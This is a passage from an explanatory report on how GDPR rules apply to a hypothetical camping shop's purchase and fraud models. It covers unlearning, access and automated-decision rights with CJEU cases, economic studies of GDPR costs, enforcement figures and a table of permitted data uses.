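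Shards make sense when training takes days. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, describes the method and reports that it removed records from a dataset of shoppers' purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. If the shop split its customers among four models, ten requests would affect all four about 78 percent of the time, and it would have to retrain everything. Each model would also learn from only 5,000 people. In the shop's earlier test, training on that many gave an accuracy of 77.1 percent, compared with 80.3 percent for 20,000, though combining the four models would recover some of the difference.

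Approximate unlearning is mainly of interest for very large models, which are too expensive to retrain for one person, but its results are hard to verify. In 2024 Jamie Hayes and colleagues found that common tests overstated how well these methods protect people, because the tests used weak attacks and averaged results over many records. A company that relies on such a method would struggle to show an authority that the person's data had been removed.

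The EDPB lists techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" among the voluntary measures that can help a company justify its use of a model. It has not said that these techniques satisfy Article 17.

Its 2024 opinion is clearer about unlawful training. Authorities can order a company to erase the part of the dataset that it used unlawfully or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. They must consider whether the order is proportionate, and they may take into account that the company could fix the problem by retraining. If the shop had trained on data from visitors who refused the merger, it would have a good case for retraining without that data instead of losing the model.

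In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

The opinion also covers companies that use a model someone else trained. If the shop bought a fraud model, it would have to reasonably check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court had found a violation. Hamburg's paper would have let the buyer ignore the seller's violations, but the EDPB allows this only if the model really is anonymous.

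### Access to scores

Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of their personal data and to information about how the company uses it. The copy includes data the company has inferred as well as data it collected. The shop would send customer 51907 their orders, log lines, tracking events and joined row, plus any score it still holds. In *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21, 2023), the CJEU held that people can ask for the actual identity of the recipients, so "our partners" is not enough if the shop knows which companies received the data.

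A customer can understand the raw row only with a short explanation:

> Your score on 1 November was 0.62. This means we expect about 62 in 100 customers with similar behaviour to buy something within 30 days. We based the score on your two orders in the past 24 months and the more than five minutes you spent looking at tents.

Some of the data may be wrong, for example if the looser match has added a colleague's visits. The customer can then have the row corrected under Article 16, and the shop should recalculate the score. The shop can't refuse by arguing that a score is only an estimate, because the visits behind it are facts. It helps to offer access before erasure, as some organisations in the EDPB's survey did, because customers can't check the data once it is erased.

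### When a score becomes an automated decision

Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When a decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human review, give their point of view and contest the decision.

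In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21, 2023), the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a customer's probability of repaying, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only prepared the decision and that the bank had made it. If the Court had accepted this, neither company would have been answerable, because the bank didn't know how the score had been calculated and SCHUFA, by its own account, had decided nothing.

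For the shop's two models, the result depends mainly on what happens to the customer.

| Question | Purchase model | Fraud model that blocks orders by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision about a person? | Yes, whether to send a voucher | Yes, whether to accept the order |
| Is it solely automated? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the effect legal or similarly significant? | Normally not | Possibly for one tent, probably for a closed account |
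| Does Article 22 apply? | Normally not | The shop should assume so |

Missing a discount of a few euros is a minor matter. In its guidelines on automated decisions, the Article 29 Working Party thought that targeted advertising usually falls below the threshold, but could reach it if a company exploited people's known weaknesses or set prices so high that some people could not buy. The purchase model could reach the threshold if the shop stopped offering vouchers and began raising prices for loyal customers.

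It is less clear whether refusing a tent order affects the customer significantly. The customer can buy a tent elsewhere, which suggests a modest effect, but the refusal comes without warning, implies dishonesty and may be repeated with every later order. If several shops shared a list of blocked customers, the effect would plainly be significant. The shop would struggle to argue that automatic blocking is necessary for its contracts, because it already knows that staff can check each flagged order within a day.

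Human review takes the fraud model outside Article 22 only if the reviewer actually assesses each order, with the authority to release it and enough information to judge it. If the model flags 500 orders a year and 130 are fraudulent, reviewers who do their job would release most of the other 370. If they release only 20, they are accepting the model's flags without real review, and the decisions are in effect automated. The shop should track how many flagged orders reviewers release and investigate if the number falls.

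*SCHUFA* also affects companies that buy scores. If an outside service rated each order and the shop refused every order rated above 80, the service would be making automated decisions and need its own justification under Article 22.

### What explanation the shop owes

Where Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how the check had worked and spent years in court seeking an answer.

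The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. Sending her the algorithm, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand them. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

If the company has trade secrets to protect, it must give the disputed information to the authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the user's. National law can't exclude the user's right to the information in every case that involves a trade secret.

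For the fraud model, an adequate answer could read:

> We stopped your order on 12 November because somebody had tried several different cards from the same internet address within an hour, and because the delivery address was new. If only one card had been tried, we would have accepted the order. Your earlier orders counted in your favour. If you reply to this message, a member of staff will review the decision.

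The shop could work out the second sentence by changing one field at a time in the stored row and rerunning the model. This may not work for fields that carry the same signal, such as scroll depth and time on page, which the shop earlier found could replace each other. Changing either one may leave the result unchanged, so the shop would have to change both together to find the reason.

An exact explanation also helps thieves. If the shop wrote that the model reacts to a third card, they would stop at two. The shop can write "several different cards" instead, so that an honest customer understands what happened without learning the threshold. If a customer demands the exact figure, the shop can give it to the authority and argue that disclosing it to the customer would defeat the fraud check.

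The purchase model normally falls outside Article 22, so the shop doesn't have to give customers the same detail. It still has to tell them that it profiles them and why, and the explanation it sends with the score takes almost no effort to provide.

To explain a decision months later, the shop needs the model's input row and the version of the model that scored it. Both may be gone, because the shop keeps the purchase model's data for only 90 days and each new version replaces the old one. For blocked orders, the shop should therefore store the few fields behind the decision with the order, along with the model's version number and the reviewer's note. Keeping these records for six months would give most customers time to complain, and an ongoing dispute would justify keeping that one record until the dispute ends.

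## What the rules cost companies and models

The shop has written two risk assessments, dropped most of its tracking fields and built a service that replaces visitor numbers with codes. Other companies have done similar work since the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and economists have tried to measure what it costs them. Most of their studies compare companies or website visitors in the EU with similar ones elsewhere, before and after that date.

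### Data storage and computing

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used a global cloud-computing provider's records from 2015 to 2021 to compare companies that operate only in the EU with similar ones in the same industry that operate only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU companies stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing, relative to the American companies.

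The method compares EU companies with similar American ones, so a recorded fall in storage doesn't mean that EU companies shrank their databases. If an EU company's storage grows from 100 units to 150 while a similar American company's grows from 100 to 200, the method records a fall of 25 percent.

The researchers used the gap to estimate that the GDPR had made data 22 percent more expensive on average, 28 percent for software companies and 15 percent for manufacturers. Companies could avoid little of the extra cost by switching to other inputs. The elasticity of substitution between data and computing was between 0.32 and 0.44, so if data became 10 percent more expensive relative to computing, a company would use only 3 or 4 percent less data per unit of computing.

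However, data are a small part of what companies spend, so variable production costs rose by only 0.6 percent in software, 0.16 percent in services and 0.08 percent in manufacturing. Across EU companies in these industries, the increase totals €18.1 billion a year. The estimate leaves out multinationals, effects on innovation and any benefits of privacy. If the shop had variable costs of €10 million and the services figure applied to it, its costs would rise by €16,000 a year, four times the extra money it earns by using the full joined table instead of past orders alone.

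*Innovation and the GDPR*, a February 2026 review of the research by Martin and von Grafenstein, rejects the 22 percent figure. The GDPR regulates both storing personal data and computing on it, so they see no reason for it to make storage more expensive relative to computing. They also point out that investment in AI more than doubled in the United States between 2018 and 2020 while it stagnated in Europe, which could explain why American cloud use grew faster. Storage fell most, by 40 percent, among manufacturers, though they hardly use more personal data than software companies do.

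These objections are not all consistent with one another. An American AI boom should have widened the gap most among software companies, not manufacturers. Some GDPR costs also grow with the amount of data a company stores, since every extra table needs a retention period and increases the potential damage from a breach. The data show fairly clearly that a gap opened after 2018, but how much of it the GDPR caused is uncertain.

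### How well models predict the people who remain

*The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) is the study closest to the shop's purchase model. It examines an online travel intermediary whose software predicts whether each visitor to a travel website will buy there. The study compares the intermediary's data from major EU countries with data from countries where the GDPR did not apply. After the GDPR took effect, the number of cookies the intermediary saw fell by 12.5 percent, but it could follow the remaining visitors for longer, and the share of visitors whose identifier it saw again rose by 8 percent.

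The probable reason is that people who refuse cookies had often avoided tracking in other ways. Suppose ten people each visit a site four times and delete their cookies after every visit. The site records 40 visitors, none of whom appears to return. If the ten refuse tracking instead, those 40 false visitors disappear and the data become cleaner.

The intermediary's predictions did not become significantly worse, and further analysis suggested that they might improve in the long run. Advertising revenue fell at first because fewer people saw the advertisements. Advertisers then bid more for those who remained, and the overall fall was not statistically significant. Aridor and colleagues argue that when privacy-conscious people leave, they make everyone else easier to predict. Those who remain may then see more relevant offers, or higher prices if a company uses the predictions to find out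 who would pay more.

The result is encouraging for companies that ask for consent properly, but it covers one industry in the first months after the GDPR took effect, when many websites only partly complied. It also does not cover the people who refused, whom the model can no longer score. The shop's own reductions lowered its purchase model's accuracy by half a percentage point, a small loss compared with losing every visitor who declines the merger.

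### Lost visits or lost records

A fall in recorded visits may mean that fewer people came or that the company counted fewer of them. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, tried to separate these two effects using Adobe's analytics data on 1,084 online firms. Comparing 2018 with 2017, they found that recorded page views and revenue from EU users both fell by about 12 percent after the GDPR took effect. Among online shops, they found an 11 percent fall in recorded page views.

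Visitors who consented viewed more pages and spent more per visit than the average visitor had before. The researchers used this change to estimate how many people had refused. Goldberg's *Balancing act* (2023), a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), gives a refusal rate of 0.6 to 11.7 percent. At 11.7 percent, refusals explain nearly all of the recorded fall, and real revenue dropped by only 0.4 percent, or about $360 a week for the average firm, compared with a recorded loss of about $9,000 a week. At 0.6 percent, most of the recorded loss was real.

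The 0.4 percent is a minimum, and Goldberg thinks the true loss was larger, because the effects of weaker marketing build up over time. Traffic from display advertisements and email fell most. If the shop's reports show 12 percent fewer visits after it installs a proper consent banner, the shop should check its orders, which don't depend on cookies, before concluding that it has lost customers.

### Fewer vendors, then more again

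*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by the same three economists, examined which outside companies more than 27,000 leading websites sent data to. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of technology vendors for EU residents fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated. Concentration here is the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares, so ten equal vendors score 0.1 and two score 0.5. Google's share rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent, according to the SIEPR brief.

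By the end of 2018 both changes had mostly disappeared, except among advertising vendors. The rebound was faster in countries whose regulators companies considered lenient, which suggests that many sites had cut vendors out of fear of fines and added them back when none came. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a similar pattern on European news sites, where the average number of third-party cookies fell from about 87 to 32 and then rose again to 58. *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, a 2026 review of web tracking research, concludes that sites embedded fewer trackers after the GDPR but that the structure of the tracking industry hardly changed.

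### What the studies can and cannot show

Most of these results come from a method called difference-in-differences, which assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the GDPR. The CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a concept paper by the authority's economists for a 2025 conference, lists problems with this method. The GDPR may also have affected the comparison group, because many companies outside the EU adopted its rules for all their customers. In that case, the studies understate the effect. Researchers also struggle to separate the effects of the law from those of changes large companies made in its name, such as Google's new app store rules.

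The paper also warns against applying results from online advertising to the rest of the economy, because advertising depends on personal data far more than most industries do. The shop is somewhere in between, since it uses advertising and analytics but earns its money by selling tents.

Traffic figures can also be weak. One study of 6,387 websites used visitor numbers that Similarweb estimates from outside the sites. The September 2026 paper *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* assesses how risky it is to draw causal conclusions from such estimates and lists this study among the research that uses them. Martin and von Grafenstein noticed an odd result in this area. Websites on heavy industry and engineering lost the most visitors, 45 percent, although few people buy industrial machinery because of a personalised advertisement.

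All four main studies use data from around 2018, and only the cloud study's data continue to 2021. Newer publications mostly examine the same years. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, compared companies worldwide by how much they sold to EU markets and found that the GDPR had reduced profits. The CNIL's paper gives the reduction as 2.1 percent for technology companies and reports no fall in their sales. Motoki and Pinto (2025), in *Regulating data*, found that American companies exposed to the GDPR lost 0.7 to 1.1 percent of their market value in the week it took effect. Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2026), in *Does privacy regulation harm content providers?*, found no difference between EU and American news websites in how many survived or how they earned money.

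Martin and von Grafenstein know of no estimates for the years after about 2021, when the CJEU decided the Meta and Schrems cases and the CNIL fined Google and Shein over their cookies. So the cost of merging data under today's case law appears to be unmeasured.

Few researchers have measured the benefits. One survey estimated that British consumers value more control over their data at £1.1 billion a year. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds GDPR reduced value but increased cybersecurity*, companies exposed to the GDPR spent more on protecting data and had about ten fewer breaches a year, which kept up to 34 million records from leaking. Studies that count only companies' costs miss these gains, since most go to customers.

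### How many companies comply

The studies measure the GDPR as companies followed it, often loosely. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites that showed a banner from 2018 to 2024, the share that let visitors reject cookies rose from 2.9 percent to 30.7 percent. It reached 61 percent in Denmark but only 14 percent in Lithuania and Bulgaria.

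The archives missed many banners, and the detection tool missed about a third of those without a reject button, so the true share with one may be lower. A reject button is only one requirement, and Shein's didn't work. Dimova and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which 72.2 percent of websites broke at least one GDPR rule.

Compliance was higher in countries whose authorities had published guidance on banners (a correlation of 0.62) or brought more cookie cases (0.42). Toubiana works for the CNIL, which has an interest in this finding, and richer or more privacy-minded countries may simply have both active authorities and careful companies. The timing in France is better evidence, because reject buttons spread there soon after the CNIL announced its fines against Google and Facebook in January 2022. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025), an audit of 2,400 websites over nine months, found that the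 share of sites with a "reject all" button rose by 9.3 percentage points after enforcement.

### How much of the fines companies have paid

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises most of the large American technology companies in the EU because their European headquarters are there. It has imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, and its fines total almost four times France's, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*. It has collected hardly any of that money. The figures below, from January 2026, come from The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) and, for the years before 2023, Echo Live's report of the same title.

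| Year | Fines imposed | Amount collected |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
| 2025 | More than €530 million | €125,000 |

*Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that by September 2026 total fines had grown to about €4.5 billion, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, less than half a percent. Irish law doesn't let the authority collect a fine until a court has confirmed it. Most of the companies have appealed, but they may still have to pay.

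Still, a fine can take years. On 21 September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over its handling of location data. The complaints behind the decision dated back as far as 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). Google challenged the fine in court seven weeks later (The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026)). By then it had already changed how it processes some user data, so a fine can have an effect even while it is unpaid.

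For small companies, enforcement is more likely to start with a complaint than with a large inquiry. The Irish authority received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, up 45 percent, and completed four large inquiries (Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*). An authority is far more likely to contact the camping shop because a customer complained about an ignored erasure request than because it decided to examine the joined table.

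The CNIL argues in its paper that companies can't suffer from high compliance costs in a country where authorities hardly enforce the law. That is true of the average company, but a shop that writes its data protection impact assessment and drops data fields still pays the full cost, while a competitor that ignores the rules pays nothing unless it is caught. Better enforcement would therefore help the compliant shop even if it raised costs overall.

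### The debate over competitiveness

The Commission defends the Digital Omnibus by estimating that it would save up to €5 billion by 2029. It also estimates that all its omnibus packages together would save less than €12 billion a year in administrative costs, or about 0.07 percent of the EU's GDP. Berjon considers even this broader figure too small to justify changing a law on fundamental rights.

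Industry complains mainly about abandoned projects, which administrative savings don't account for. In annual surveys by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, 14 percent of companies reported in 2019 that the GDPR had stopped an innovation project. That share has been between 56 and 100 percent every year since 2020. In 2024, half of the companies said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI.

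Bitkom lobbies on these questions, and a manager may blame the GDPR for a project that would have failed anyway. In surveys by ZEW, an economic research institute, the tendency is the same but the numbers are smaller. The share of German information companies saying that the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI rose from 13 percent in 2020 to 24 percent in 2024. In ZEW's data, sales from entirely new products fell by 0.9 percent, while sales from improvements to existing products rose by 1.8 percent. This shift is modest but could matter if it continued for years.

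Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the GDPR has significantly harmed innovation, but they disagree about the remedy. Martin, who studies innovation, would loosen the restrictions on collecting and sharing data and reconsider data minimisation. Von Grafenstein, a lawyer, thinks the law already permits most of what companies want and that they hold back because they are unsure what it means. He would keep the principles and make them easier to apply, for example through certification. The shop's experience supports him on purpose limitation, since it can reuse its logs for fraud detection, but supports Martin on consent, where the rules are clear and still prohibit the purchase model for everyone who refuses.

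Privacy groups argue that looser rules would not help companies in Europe much. noyb says that most European companies have neither the data nor the capital to compete with the large American ones. Berjon argues that reliable rules are a competitive advantage, because companies invest when they know which rules will apply, and uncertainty favours the largest companies. For that reason he opposes changing the definition of personal data.

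There is little evidence on this. Martin and von Grafenstein found only one study that tested whether the GDPR had increased trust, and that study found that it had not. The existing rules also favour large companies in some ways. The largest vendors gained market share in 2018, and Demirer and colleagues found that the cost of data rose less for larger companies. Berjon's argument is more convincing as a warning about rewriting the rules than as a description of how well they have worked for small firms so far.

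### What the shop may do with the joined table

The table shows how the current rules apply to the uses the shop has considered. "Barred in practice" means that the law has no exception the shop could realistically meet, or that the exception would require the consent people have refused.

| Use of the merged data | Result | Condition or reason | Duty that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging suspicious payments from logs and orders | Goes ahead | Staff check each flagged order | Legitimate interest, Article 6(1)(f) |
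| Scoring people who agreed to the merger, to send vouchers | Goes ahead | Reduced fields, 90-day retention and a finished DPIA | Consent, Article 6(1)(a) |
| Counting visitors and buyers by region to plan stock | Goes ahead | Large groups and a little noise | The test for anonymous data |
| Predicting purchases from old security logs | Needs changes | Ask for consent, or use new logs after updating the notice | Purpose limitation, Article 5(1)(b) |
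| Adding mouse movements to the purchase model | Needs changes | Leave them out, since they add a tenth of a point | Data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) |
| Training on a full year of individual records | Needs changes | Use weekly totals for seasonal patterns | Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) |
| Including visits to halal or gluten-free pages | Needs changes | Record them as "food" before the join | Special-category data, Article 9 |
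| Refusing flagged orders automatically | Needs changes | Let staff make the decision | Automated decisions, Article 22 |
| Selling a row per visitor to a research firm | Needs changes | Sell group counts instead | Lawful basis for the disclosure, Article 6 |
| Scoring people who refused the merger, to send vouchers | Barred in practice | The shop asked and they said no | Fairness, Article 5(1)(a) |
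| Scoring customers who objected to marketing | Barred in practice | The objection is final | Right to object, Article 21 |
| Adding visits to the vendor's other clients without consent | Barred in practice | Visitors would not expect it | Legitimate interest, Article 6(1)(f) |
| Guessing customers' health or religion to choose offers | Barred in practice | Needs explicit consent, which few would give | Special-category data, Article 9 |
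| Keeping every event for future models | Barred in practice | The CJEU ruled out unlimited storage for advertising | Data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) |
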